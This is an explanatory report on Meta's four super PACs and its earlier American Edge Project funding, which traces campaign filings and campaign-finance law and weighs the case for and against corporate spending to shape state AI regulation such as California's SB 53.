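# Meta's super PACs against state AI regulation

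## The committees, their legal form and their funding

Meta set up two political committees in 2025 to help elect state politicians who favor light regulation of AI. It announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California in August and the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in states across the country, in September. Its stated aim was to prevent a "patchwork" of differing state technology laws. Meta put $65 million into these two committees. In November 2025 it added two smaller ones for the 2026 elections, Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats, and Forge the Future Project, which backs Republicans. The first two committees refunded $25 million to Meta in July and August 2026, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which relays reporting by *The New York Times*.

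### What the law allows

American election law treats contributions differently from independent expenditures. A contribution is money given to a candidate, who decides how to use it. An independent expenditure is money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any candidate. For example, a company might pay for a television advertisement praising a state senator without involving the senator's campaign.

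In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not limit independent expenditures by corporations. The majority reasoned that spending outside a candidate's control does not corrupt the candidate in the way a contribution might. Two years later, the Court applied the ruling to state elections in a case from Montana. Many people disagree with the majority's reasoning. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by a group that wants the ruling overturned, argues that such spending affects who can run and what the winners do in office.

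The ruling made super PACs possible. A super PAC is a political action committee (PAC) that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Meta can spend tens of millions of dollars on state races, although federal law bars all corporations from donating to federal candidates, as the company notes on its political engagement page. For federal races, it has run a conventional PAC since 2011, through which its employees can support candidates. State races fall under state rules, and many states let companies give directly to candidates, often with a cap. In August 2025 Meta gave 20 members of the California legislature up to $5,900 each, the state's limit per election. A month earlier it had moved $20 million into its own California committee, which is not subject to that cap because it spends independently of candidates. Both figures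 come from a CalMatters analysis in Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*.

A 527 organization is a political group that is tax-exempt under Section 527 of the tax code and must report its donors and spending. Some 527s file these reports with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), while others file with federal election regulators or a state. Groups that work only on state or local races can skip the IRS form if they already file public reports with a state. In a year without a general election, a 527 may file only twice, so a donation made in September may not become public until the end-of-year report.

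A group can be both a super PAC and a 527, because the first term refers to what a committee may do and the second to its tax status. Strictly, super PACs are committees registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign finance. Meta's committees are 527s for state races, but reporters call them super PACs because they work the same way.

A 501(c)(4) group is a "social welfare" nonprofit that may campaign on issues and need not name its donors publicly. Money that passes through one can become dark money, meaning political spending whose original source is not publicly disclosed. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) from the wider AI industry, had about $50 million in August 2026, when it launched a 527 called Building the Future, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). If the nonprofit pays for the 527,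 the 527 can accurately report the nonprofit as its donor, but voters still won't know who originally gave the money.

Astroturfing is a different complaint, though critics often make both at once. It means making a campaign run or paid for by a few interests look like independent support from many people or groups. A group can do this even if it files every form on time. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on "grassroots."

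### The four committees

The California committee came first. Meta's vice president of public policy, Brian Rice, and his colleague Greg Maurer run it as its officers. It backs candidates "regardless of party," according to a spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. At the launch, Meta told Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, that it would wait until the committee was running to work out who had the final say over which candidates to back.

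Meta hired Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, to run its national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* described the committee as a "nonfederal" PAC that would support state candidates of either party. Meta said it was putting in "tens of millions" of dollars but could not yet name the first states or say how many people the committee would employ.

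The partisan committees followed within two months. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that keeps a database of 527 filings, the first reporting period began on November 18, 2025, for Making Our Tomorrow, the Democratic committee, and two days later for Forge the Future Project, the Republican one. Nhi Pham is treasurer of the Democratic committee and Khaki Brownlow of the Republican one. Both committees list Meta as a related organization, and neither took in any money before the end of 2025.

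Making Our Tomorrow, the committee for Democrats, also registered with the state of Illinois as an independent expenditure committee in February 2026. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, a page of state campaign-finance records, lists its chair there as Brian Rice, the Meta executive who also helps run the California committee. So Meta kept at least part of the operation in-house, though the national committee may have outside managers.

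Some early coverage wrongly described the committees as working on congressional races. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Making Our Tomorrow would do so in Illinois and Forge the Future Project in Texas. The states are plausible, but both committees told the IRS that their purpose is to support or oppose "state and local candidates," and Meta describes all four committees as vehicles for electing state candidates. ProPublica's database also leaves out any committee that the FEC regulates, and a committee buying advertisements in congressional races would have to report them to the FEC. The mistake is easy to make because Meta's plans were reported as part of the 2026 midterms, and most of the other big AI money in those elections went to congressional races.

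### Where the $65 million went

AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reports that Meta put the $65 million into two super PACs, while Anastasakos reports four. The filings mostly explain the difference, although one step requires some inference. The table lists the payments. Entries from ProPublica's *California* page come from the national committee's own reports to the IRS.

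| Date | From | To | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Meta | California committee | $20 million | CalMatters, in Piedmont Exedra |
| September 24, 2025 | Meta | National committee | $45 million | ProPublica |
| February 12, 2026 | Meta | Making Our Tomorrow | $750,000 | Follow the Money IL |
| February 17, 2026 | National committee | Two payments, very probably one to each partisan committee | $2 million each | ProPublica |

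If CalMatters reported the month correctly, the California committee had its money weeks before the public heard of it. The first two payments already total $65 million, with nothing left over for the partisan committees, so their money must either have come out of that sum or been added to it.

Most of the two partisan committees' money appears to have come from the national committee. Each partisan committee reported income of $2.75 million for the first quarter of 2026, or $5.5 million between them. In the same quarter, the national committee made its two payments of $2 million, both on the same day. ProPublica's summary does not name the recipients, but it ranks the national committee among California's largest donors to 527 organizations, with about $6 million given, so the committee was certainly passing money to other political groups. The partisan committees are very likely the recipients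 of the two payments, because their accounts had been empty and they took in equal sums that quarter.

Making Our Tomorrow's total of $2.75 million equals the $2 million it received from the national committee plus the $750,000 that Illinois records as a direct gift from Meta. Forge the Future Project had the same total, so Meta may have given it $750,000 directly as well, but that is a guess. The $6 million figure is more than the national committee's payments to these two groups, even if the committee also provided Forge the Future's remaining $750,000. The national committee presumably made other gifts that ProPublica's summary does not list.

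Both accounts are partly right, because Meta put $65 million into two committees, and one of them passed a small part of it on to two others. Adding the partisan committees' $5.5 million to the $65 million would count about $4 million twice. Including Meta's separate direct gift of $750,000 would bring the total to at least $65.75 million before the refunds. That is only about one percent more, so "$65 million" remains a fair figure. It excludes the $5 million Meta gave to California Leads, a separate committee that Google also funds.

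The same ProPublica page lists about $46 million in gifts from Meta to 527 organizations, which is roughly the $45 million plus some smaller gifts. The $20 million for California is missing, probably because of the exemption for groups that work only on state races and report to a state, since the California committee fits that description. A total based on the IRS data alone would miss nearly a third of Meta's spending.

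### One donor or several

Meta's California committee became public in late August 2025, on the same day as Leading the Future, a much more prominent rival super PAC. Leading the Future's chief backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It began as a $100 million campaign, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead*. The AI search company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale also backed it at launch.

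Leading the Future copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who support regulation the industry opposes, and spending generously on allies in both parties. A jointly funded super PAC can pursue only the goals its donors share. The crypto companies agreed easily because they all wanted hostile politicians out of office.

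A committee with a single donor does not have to consult other funders. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Nguyen that Meta was free to add partners but would lose some control if it did. Nguyen wrote that Meta could use that control to run attack advertisements against a candidate who supports AI but whose ideas about regulation would help Meta's competitors. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, suggested one reason Meta and its competitors might disagree about regulation. Meta has in the past released AI models for anyone to download and use, and it may want rules that suit that approach and do little for its rivals.

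Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he also controls the committee. Rick Hasen, an election law scholar at UCLA, told Nguyen that the committee is in effect a way for Zuckerberg to spend the company's money on his own political choices. Elon Musk, by contrast, put more than $235 million of his own money into the 2024 elections. At Google, no single shareholder could make such a decision alone. This seems to me a real difference between the two models, and it concerns Meta's other shareholders at least as much as voters.

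Other companies had their own super PACs before Meta did. Airbnb set one up for the 2025 New York mayoral election, and Uber has several, including one in California. But the experts Nguyen cited called the practice exceedingly rare, and both companies have far less money than Meta. Meta's reasons for acting alone are mostly a matter of speculation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit critical of the large technology companies, suspected that other technology companies had not invited Meta to join them after Zuckerberg tried to hire away their researchers.

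The money in the pooled version still comes from a handful of very rich donors. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). All of the $25 million that the main committee raised in the first quarter of that year came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Brockman later told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

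The two operations also look similar in structure. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Each received $5 million in the first quarter of 2026. Meta's national committee appears to have funded its own pair in the same way, on a smaller scale. Leading the Future works mainly on congressional races, but it also has state operations and sent $3 million to a Florida committee in the same quarter.

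Meta's four committees are all 527s, which have to disclose their donors. The clearest structural difference is that Leading the Future's network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which has $50 million and does not have to disclose its donors. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending by technology companies, classes it as dark money for that reason.

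## Meta's case for the spending and the case against it

Meta has given much the same reasons for its committees since it announced them. It argues that states are passing conflicting technology laws and that Congress is unlikely to replace them with a national law. It concludes that a company with so much invested in AI is justified in openly supporting state politicians who agree with it. Some critics disagree with the laws Meta wants, while others object to any company spending this much on elections.

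### Meta's argument

When Meta launched the national committee, it said that state lawmakers had introduced more than 1,100 bills in 2025. A spokesperson, Rachel Holland, told Axios that poorly crafted state proposals could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. The committee's stated aims are defending US technology companies and American leadership in technology, advocating for AI progress, and "putting parents in charge" of how their children use apps and AI. The California committee has essentially the same aims.

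Chatbots probably best illustrate what Meta calls a patchwork. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks legislation for clients, describes several new chatbot laws. California requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. New York requires AI companions to have a protocol for users who talk about harming themselves. Maine requires a business to disclose that its chatbot is not human if customers might otherwise be misled. Utah restricts what mental health chatbots may do with users' data. A company that offers one chatbot nationwide must check it against all of these laws. It can often satisfy several by following the strictest, so its costs don't double with every new state, but it still needs people to read the laws and keep up with changes. Colorado, for example, passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then delayed it until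 June 2026.

Meta's competitors make the same complaint, including Anthropic, an AI company that supports more regulation than Meta does. In a statement praising a new California law, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations."

Congress seemed unlikely to help when Meta set up the committees. A proposal to stop states from making their own AI laws for ten years had just failed in the Senate, 99 to 1. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that influence over AI policy had moved from Washington to the states. Bills also tend to pass more easily in state legislatures than in Congress.

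This argument's weak point is that state legislators cannot pass a national law. Electing friendlier ones may give Meta fewer or milder state laws, but not necessarily uniform ones. If Meta only wanted uniformity, it could ask every other state to copy California. The argument therefore also depends on Meta's claim that many of the proposed laws are bad in themselves.

### What the 1,100 figure counts

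Axios described Meta's figure of 1,100 as a count of "tech policy" proposals, and CIO Dive described it as a count of "AI-related bills." Neither gives Meta's source, but CIO Dive's description fits the published counts well. MultiState had counted 1,136 AI-related bills by late November 2025, and the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025).

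The number is accurate, but it is a poor measure of the burden on AI companies. MultiState counts any bill related to AI, including bills that create study groups, pay for AI education or offer incentives for investment. Some of these would help Meta. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* found that 301 of the 1,080 bills in an earlier count concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio.

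Most of the bills also failed. States had enacted 136 by late November, and only 26 of those put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. Most of the 26 were narrow. A Nebraska law, for example, stops health insurers' reviewers from denying care based solely on an algorithm.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) used a stricter test, counting only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It found 210 such bills in 42 states, and about 9% of them became law. It also found that lawmakers were moving from broad frameworks like Colorado's toward narrower disclosure rules. So state policy was already moving in Meta's direction before the national committee had spent anything.

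Failed bills still cost companies money, because their lobbyists have to follow them, and a bill that fails one year may pass the next. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told CIO Dive that he was a little surprised by how hard AI companies were fighting fairly mild proposals. He thinks they expect much bigger demands later and are preparing for them.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety law, on September 29, 2025. A month earlier, Meta had announced its California committee and warned that the state's "regulatory environment could stifle innovation." The law's main duties apply only to the largest AI developers, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* names Meta as one of them.

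SB 53 covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All covered developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

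The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill a "very light-touch approach" because developers choose their own safety standards and mostly just have to disclose them. Lawmakers had weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns, dropping a requirement for independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million. The last changes came on September 5, soon after Meta announced the California committee. The timing suggests that Meta's money may have influenced the changes, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and the industry was already lobbying on the bill.

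Meta had openly fought the previous version, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for harm caused by their models. In 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, sent State Senator Scott Wiener a five-page letter criticizing the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Newsom vetoed it.

Meta was much quieter about SB 53. It is not on the lists of supporters and opponents published by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). However, six of the eight opponents, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, are on Meta's list of associations and membership organizations. Meta says it does not agree with every position such groups take, so their opposition does not prove that Meta opposed the bill.

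Transformer reported in *SB 53 might actually pass* that opponents complained, mostly in private in Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. It did not say whether Meta was among them. ArcaMax reported that Holland would not comment on whether Meta opposed any of the bills then before Newsom.

The lobbying totals don't settle the question either. ArcaMax put Meta's spending at $219,800 for the first half of 2025, while CalMatters found at least $4.6 million for the whole year, far more than in any earlier year. If the two figures measure the same thing, Meta spent about 95% of the money in the second half, when SB 53 and many other bills were up for decision. But they may well measure different things, and neither shows what Meta spent on any one bill.

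After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta told KQED that the law was "a positive step" toward balanced regulation (*Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*). Lawmakers may have made the bill mild enough for Meta to like, or Meta may have seen no point in criticizing a law it could no longer stop. Either way, SB 53 is a poor example of the harmful state laws that Meta says it wants to prevent.

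### Parents and app stores

The aim of "putting parents in charge" matches Meta's existing campaign for laws that require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child can download an app. Meta argues that parents could then approve everything in one place. It calls child safety laws a "patchwork" too.

There is a reasonable case for requiring app stores to check children's ages, since checking once is simpler than checking separately in every app. Meta supports this new legal duty, so it is evidently not against regulation in general. But most of the work would fall to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores.

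### Objections to what Meta wants

Critics most often say that Meta is trying to buy rules for itself, and that AI is only part of what it wants. Meta also needs places to build data centers. It is building three in Texas, one of the first two states where its partisan committees spent money, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Common Dreams reported that many communities are fighting such projects because of their effect on electricity prices and water.

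California considered a bill in 2025 to protect consumers from higher electricity rates caused by data centers. Lawmakers reduced it to a study after "aggressive lobbying" by the Data Center Coalition and other groups, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*. Meta lists the coalition among its memberships. A legislator who wins with Meta's help will vote on data centers, privacy and children's online safety as well as AI.

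Meta says openly that it supports candidates whose positions are consistent with its "public policy views and business interests." This does not answer the objection that rules written to suit Meta might be worse for everyone else. Meta responds that strict rules would eliminate jobs, slow growth, and put California's lead in technology at risk. Newsom has pointed out that the state is already home to more than half of the world's top AI companies, so its existing laws, at least, have not driven the industry away.

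Critics also worry that Meta could run attack ads against its competitors' political allies. When Nguyen raised this possibility in September 2025, Meta had not yet run any such ads. There is some evidence that Meta's interests differ from its competitors'. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because mandatory disclosure would create "a level playing field," while Meta's trade groups opposed the bill. The app store proposal would burden Apple and Google. But Meta has also worked with Google, one of its largest competitors, as both fund California Leads.

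### Objections to the money itself

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project is one of the harshest critics of Meta's committees. The group's California branch supported SB 53, and she called the signed law "a key victory," according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Meta also welcomed the law, so her objection to the committees is not only about policy.

Haworth argues that legislators fear a technology company will spend a fortune to help their opponents, not that it will run advertisements in favor of Facebook. She told Nguyen that the timing of the California launch, just before Newsom had to sign or veto that year's bills, was "designed for maximum intimidation." Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, described a similar "chilling effect" to CalMatters, in the analysis republished by Piedmont Exedra. Even legislators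 whom nobody has targeted see the war chest and worry about their next election.

This effect is hard to measure because the threat could work without Meta spending anything. SB 53 is some evidence against it, at least in the short term. The state Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 about two weeks after the launch, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). But the bill was already mild by then, and a legislator who expects opposition may never introduce a stricter one.

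Meta says it generally prefers to back incumbents or enter open races rather than unseat officials, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Begins $65 Million Election Push To Advance AI Agenda*. That makes the threat to sitting officials less credible, but it also means much of the money helps people who are already voting on bills that affect Meta, which worries critics of corporate influence. Meta says it expects nothing in return for its contributions.

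CalMatters found that Meta spent nearly $30 million to influence California politics in 2025, about 150 times the nearly $200,000 that TechEquity spent on state issue advocacy. Two thirds of Meta's total went to its own committee, which could save the money for later elections. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* put Meta's spending on lobbying in Washington at $13.8 million in six months, and cited the consumer group Public Citizen on the rapid growth of AI lobbying in general.

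Defenders of the spending can reply that Meta's opponents have money too. Labor unions have long been among the largest political spenders in California, and several supported SB 53. Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards, announced a $15 million campaign aimed at conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). By the summer of 2026, super PACs on both sides were spending in state races (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

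This is a good reply to anyone who condemns Meta's spending but welcomes similar spending by its opponents. It does not work against Campaign Legal Center, which objects to both. The group counts Anthropic among the AI companies, executives and investors that gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, even though Anthropic supports more regulation than most of the others. The comparison with unions is also imperfect, because union money comes from many members who elect their leaders, whereas Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta.

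Meta replies that its executives' personal political preferences do not influence its contributions, and that a board committee of independent directors oversees its policy on contributions. This is weak assurance, because Meta does not say that these directors approve individual candidates, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and so can decide who sits on the board. Executives at other companies also make political donations without asking shareholders, but those shareholders can vote the directors out.

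Zuckerberg's control matters more if the committees take up issues other than AI. Hasen, the election law scholar, told Nguyen that nothing prevented Zuckerberg from using the California committee for other causes. For example, it could spend on ballot measures, as Uber, DoorDash and three other companies did in 2020. They put over $180 million into a measure that let them treat drivers as contractors.

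## Whether the sponsor was hidden: the committees compared with the American Edge Project

Years before it set up the committees, Meta paid for political advocacy through the American Edge Project. The group described itself as a coalition and campaigned against antitrust bills, and later against AI regulation. Critics called it a front for Facebook, Meta's name until 2021. It is the obvious precedent for the charge that Meta's committees present one company's money as broader support.

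### A coalition with one donor

According to *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation*, a May 2022 Washington Post investigation, Facebook began planning American Edge before the 2020 presidential election because it expected candidates to attack the big technology companies. The group incorporated in late 2019 as a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors publicly.

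Most people could first have learned of the American Edge Project in May 2020, when Romm reported in *Facebook is quietly helping to set up a new pro-tech advocacy group* that Facebook was working on it behind the scenes. Facebook confirmed that it was "contributing to" the group. A consultant who advised American Edge called Facebook one of "a diverse set of stakeholders."

The group's first tax return makes that description look misleading. Between December 2019 and October 2020, American Edge received only one donation, of $4 million. The return did not name the donor, but Facebook had already said it was contributing. Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*, a watchdog report also from May 2022, concluded that Facebook was the sole funder.

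American Edge's leadership and membership looked much more diverse than its funding. Its three directors were a former Democratic congressman, a former Republican governor and Bradley Smith, a former chair of the Federal Election Commission well known for opposing campaign finance rules. A Republican and a Democrat jointly led its advisory panel on the economy, another bipartisan pair led the one on the open internet, and retired security officials led a third. By late 2021 the group also had 24 member organizations, including conservative think tanks and minority business associations.

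At least half of the coalition's members had a financial tie to Facebook or to American Edge, which Facebook funded. American Edge gave eight of them grants of $7,500 to $25,000 in 2020, and the Tech Transparency Project found that Facebook paid at least four others directly.

Facebook's political engagement page listed the National Black Chamber of Commerce as a recipient of company money from 2015 to 2019. In 2020 the chamber dropped off that list and received $10,000 from American Edge instead. The chamber's president then wrote opinion pieces arguing that Black-owned businesses needed technology platforms. The switch may have been a coincidence, but Facebook's own disclosures no longer showed the connection.

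The grants were small, though. The eight in 2020 totaled $100,000. Grantable's *American Edge*, a profile based on the group's tax returns, gives yearly totals that add up to about $1.2 million through 2025, less than 1% of what American Edge spent. A think tank that already opposes regulation would say so without a $10,000 grant, so the money probably bought more publicity for existing opinions rather than new ones. Some of the publicity was clearly coordinated. Four grant recipients tweeted the same American Edge advertisement with the same hashtag on September 30 or October 1, 2020.

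### The campaign against the antitrust bills

American Edge said in its first advertisement, in August 2020, that technology was keeping the country connected. Its tone changed after a House committee approved a package of antitrust bills in June 2021. In a television advertisement that August, it showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia and asked who would lead the future. The Tech Transparency Project traced more than $5.4 million in advertising through December 2021, using advertising databases and the prices that newsletters charged sponsors. Nearly $1 million went to newsletters read mainly by people who work in Washington politics.

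Small-business figures delivered much of American Edge's message. In March 2022 Clayton Stanley, who runs an economic development organization in Mississippi, wrote in a regional business journal that the country should work with digital platforms instead of attacking them. He also starred in a national American Edge advertisement. Similar opinion pieces appeared in newspapers from California to New Hampshire. The Washington Post found that some of the campaigns disclosed American Edge's backing, but none mentioned Facebook.

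A person familiar with the group's formation explained the reasoning to the Post: "Facebook can't be the messenger." The argument would be less believable coming from the company, so the company looked for a proxy. The quote is the best evidence that hiding Facebook's role was part of the plan. It comes from one anonymous source, but it fits the way the advertisements worked.

The arrangement also let Facebook take two positions. In early 2021, the company ran advertisements in its own name welcoming updated internet regulation. Over about five weeks in the same period, American Edge placed 35 sponsored messages in Washington newsletters, warning that the United States could lose its technological lead, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Launches P.R. Blitz Ahead of Zuckerberg Testimony*. A few Facebook executives worried that taking both positions would look hypocritical,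 two people told the Post, although a company can support privacy rules and oppose antitrust bills without contradicting itself.

American Edge also paid for evidence of public support, commissioning five polls from the research company Ipsos between October 2020 and September 2021. Its advisers cited the results in opinion pieces. In one poll, 85% of voters agreed that technology companies make products that improve people's lives. A separate 2021 poll by Vox and Data for Progress found that 59% supported breaking up the largest technology companies. Both results could easily be right, because people can like a product and still think its maker is too powerful, but American Edge asked the question that helped its case.

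After the 2022 investigations, the American Edge Project still introduced itself as a coalition, without mentioning Meta, in the cover letter to its materials for newly elected members of Congress (American Edge Project, 2023). The materials called regulating technology companies a "comparatively low priority" for voters, although 51% of those polled had rated it a priority. The letter warned that the bills could cost the economy up to $319 billion, a figure from a trade group to which Meta belongs.

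### What the group and Facebook said in reply

Doug Kelly, American Edge's chief executive, told The Washington Post that the group had displayed Facebook's name prominently on its home page since launch. The Post confirmed that the website listed Facebook as an affiliate. Kelly also said that American Edge had not paid Stanley to appear in its advertisements. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said the company had "been clear" about its support and that the antitrust bills could weaken American competitiveness.

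These replies have some merit. The blog Pluralistic (2022) described American Edge as "secretly founded and bankrolled by Facebook." That overstates the secrecy, since the Post had reported the company's involvement two years earlier and Facebook had confirmed it. Some of the group's partners also disclosed that it funded them. A national security paper from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, acknowledged American Edge's money on its last page. But its author told the Post that American Edge had helped decide the general content and had changed some of the wording.

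People who saw Stanley on television had no reason to look up American Edge, and its website listed Facebook as an affiliate rather than as the source of the money.

The Tech Transparency Project criticizes dark money, but its own disclosure is incomplete. It names several of its funders, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations, but its parent organization, Campaign for Accountability, does not publish a full list of donors. This doesn't change the project's figures, which come from a tax return and commercial databases that others can check.

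### Who has paid for it since

American Edge's income rose from $4 million in its first financial year to $34 million in the year ending October 2021 and $47.5 million the year after. Facebook gave $34 million, according to Mammoth Times' *Facebook was the main donor to a group that fought antitrust reforms* (2023). Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* adds this to the original donation for a Meta total of $38 million over the first two years.

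American Edge's tax returns show income of $38,025,000 for those two years, so all funders other than Meta gave about $25,000 combined. Kelly told the Post in May 2022 that the group had started with a "seed grant" from Meta and had since found additional funders. He may have meant funders who arrived after October 2021. If not, they had given less than 0.1 percent of the group's income for those two years.

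No public record shows who has funded American Edge since then. It has taken in about $129 million over those four years, roughly twice what Meta put into its super PACs. The 2023 return lists no income from membership dues, according to Intellispect, a database of nonprofit filings. Excluding investment income, American Edge received exactly $24 million in contributions in 2024 and exactly $26 million in 2025. Such round totals suggest a few very large gifts rather than a broad membership. Meta is the obvious candidate, but the returns don't prove that it was the donor.

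### The turn to AI

Between February and June 2024, American Edge spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements about AI. Transformer found two recurring arguments in them, that regulation would hurt small businesses and that it would let China overtake the United States. American Edge had used essentially the same arguments against the antitrust bills. One advertisement described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation." Others asked people to send their representatives a template letter opposing "anti-innovation legislation," without specifying which bills.

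Between 6 million and 7.5 million people saw the advertisements, which accounted for well under 1% of the $34 million American Edge spent in that financial year. The group also sponsored political newsletters and published opinion pieces, including one in Newsweek by two of its directors.

Kelly replied to Transformer that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that American Edge was informing people about the threat. He did not address who was funding the campaign. Meta did not respond.

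The American Edge Project stayed active on AI after Meta created its own committees. On a 2025 version of its home page, it urged policymakers to support both open- and closed-source AI and avoid "misguided regulations." In a piece on AI policy for Capitol Weekly, a California political publication, Kelly urged the state to adopt industry standards that foster innovation. The note at the end described American Edge as "an advocacy group" and did not mention Meta. In September 2026, *To beat China in AI, America must work with communities* (Kelly, 2026) discussed the more than 200 local moratoriums on data centers and promoted a compact meant to protect electricity customers. Meta has an obvious interest in that subject because it is building data centers.

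American Edge spent $28.2 million in the year ending October 2025, when Meta launched its first two committees. It made 14 grants, including ones to the Latino Coalition and the US Minority Chamber of Commerce. So the committees did not replace American Edge, although it is unclear whether Meta still funds it.

### How the committees compare

Meta was much more open about the committees than about the American Edge Project. When it announced the national committee, it said that "Meta is launching an effort" to elect state candidates who embrace AI, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation*. An early version of Meta's political engagement page named the first two committees, and the company later added the partisan pair.

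| Is Meta identified... | American Edge | California committee | National committee | Partisan committees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in public filings? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| in the group's name? | No | Yes | No | No |
| in its advertisements? | Not in those the Post examined | Yes, through the committee's name | Not through the committee's name | Not through the committees' names |
| by Meta itself? | As a group it worked with | As its own vehicle | As its own vehicle | As its own vehicles |

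Meta lists American Edge on the same page, among more than 70 outside groups it worked with in 2025, including think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Cato Institute. The list comes with a disclaimer that inclusion is not an endorsement. It gives no amounts, so a reader could not tell from it that Meta had once supplied nearly all of American Edge's money.

The California committee is the most transparent of the four, but Meta deserves limited credit for the committee's name. California's Political Reform Act requires a sponsored committee to include its sponsor's name in its own, and a donor who provides at least 80% of a committee's money counts as a sponsor. Meta has been the committee's only known donor, so it could not have chosen a name that left Meta out, such as "Californians for Innovation." Meta was free to choose the other words in the name, and it used four whose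 initials spell "Meta."

The names of the other three committees do not reveal Meta's involvement, and "American Technology Excellence Project" sounds rather like "American Edge Project." Political advertisements normally have to identify the committee that paid for them, so any advertisement from the California committee should include the word "Meta." One from Making Our Tomorrow might not, unless state law also requires it to list major donors. Meta's sponsorship could then be as hidden from viewers as it was with American Edge.

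Both partisan committees list Meta as a related organization in the IRS data on ProPublica, but American Edge's tax returns contain no indication of a link to Meta.

This is still more work than most voters will do, and some of the information came late. The two partisan committees first reported income in filings that covered January through March 2026. Those filings came after the March primaries in Texas and Illinois, where the committees first spent money, though Illinois voters could have found Meta's direct gift in state records. Most of the partisan committees' money also seems to have come through the national committee, so a voter tracing it would have to check a second group's filings. Those would lead the voter to Meta, but anyone looking for American Edge's donors would only get as far as a nonprofit that doesn't have to name them.

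### Whether "astroturfing" is the right word

American Edge fits the usual meaning of astroturfing, at least in its campaign against the antitrust bills. Facebook supplied almost all of the money, while paid coalition members and local business owners made the support look broad. The campaign was deceptive because it made this support look independent of the company. Sincere support can be used this way too, and these were real people who may have believed what they said, since many small businesses do depend on Facebook to find customers.

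The label is less certain for the AI campaign, because nobody outside the group knows who paid for it. If the donors turned out to be a wide range of companies, "coalition" would be a fair description. Still, the template letters were designed to reach lawmakers as the views of individual voters, which is very close to the classic technique.

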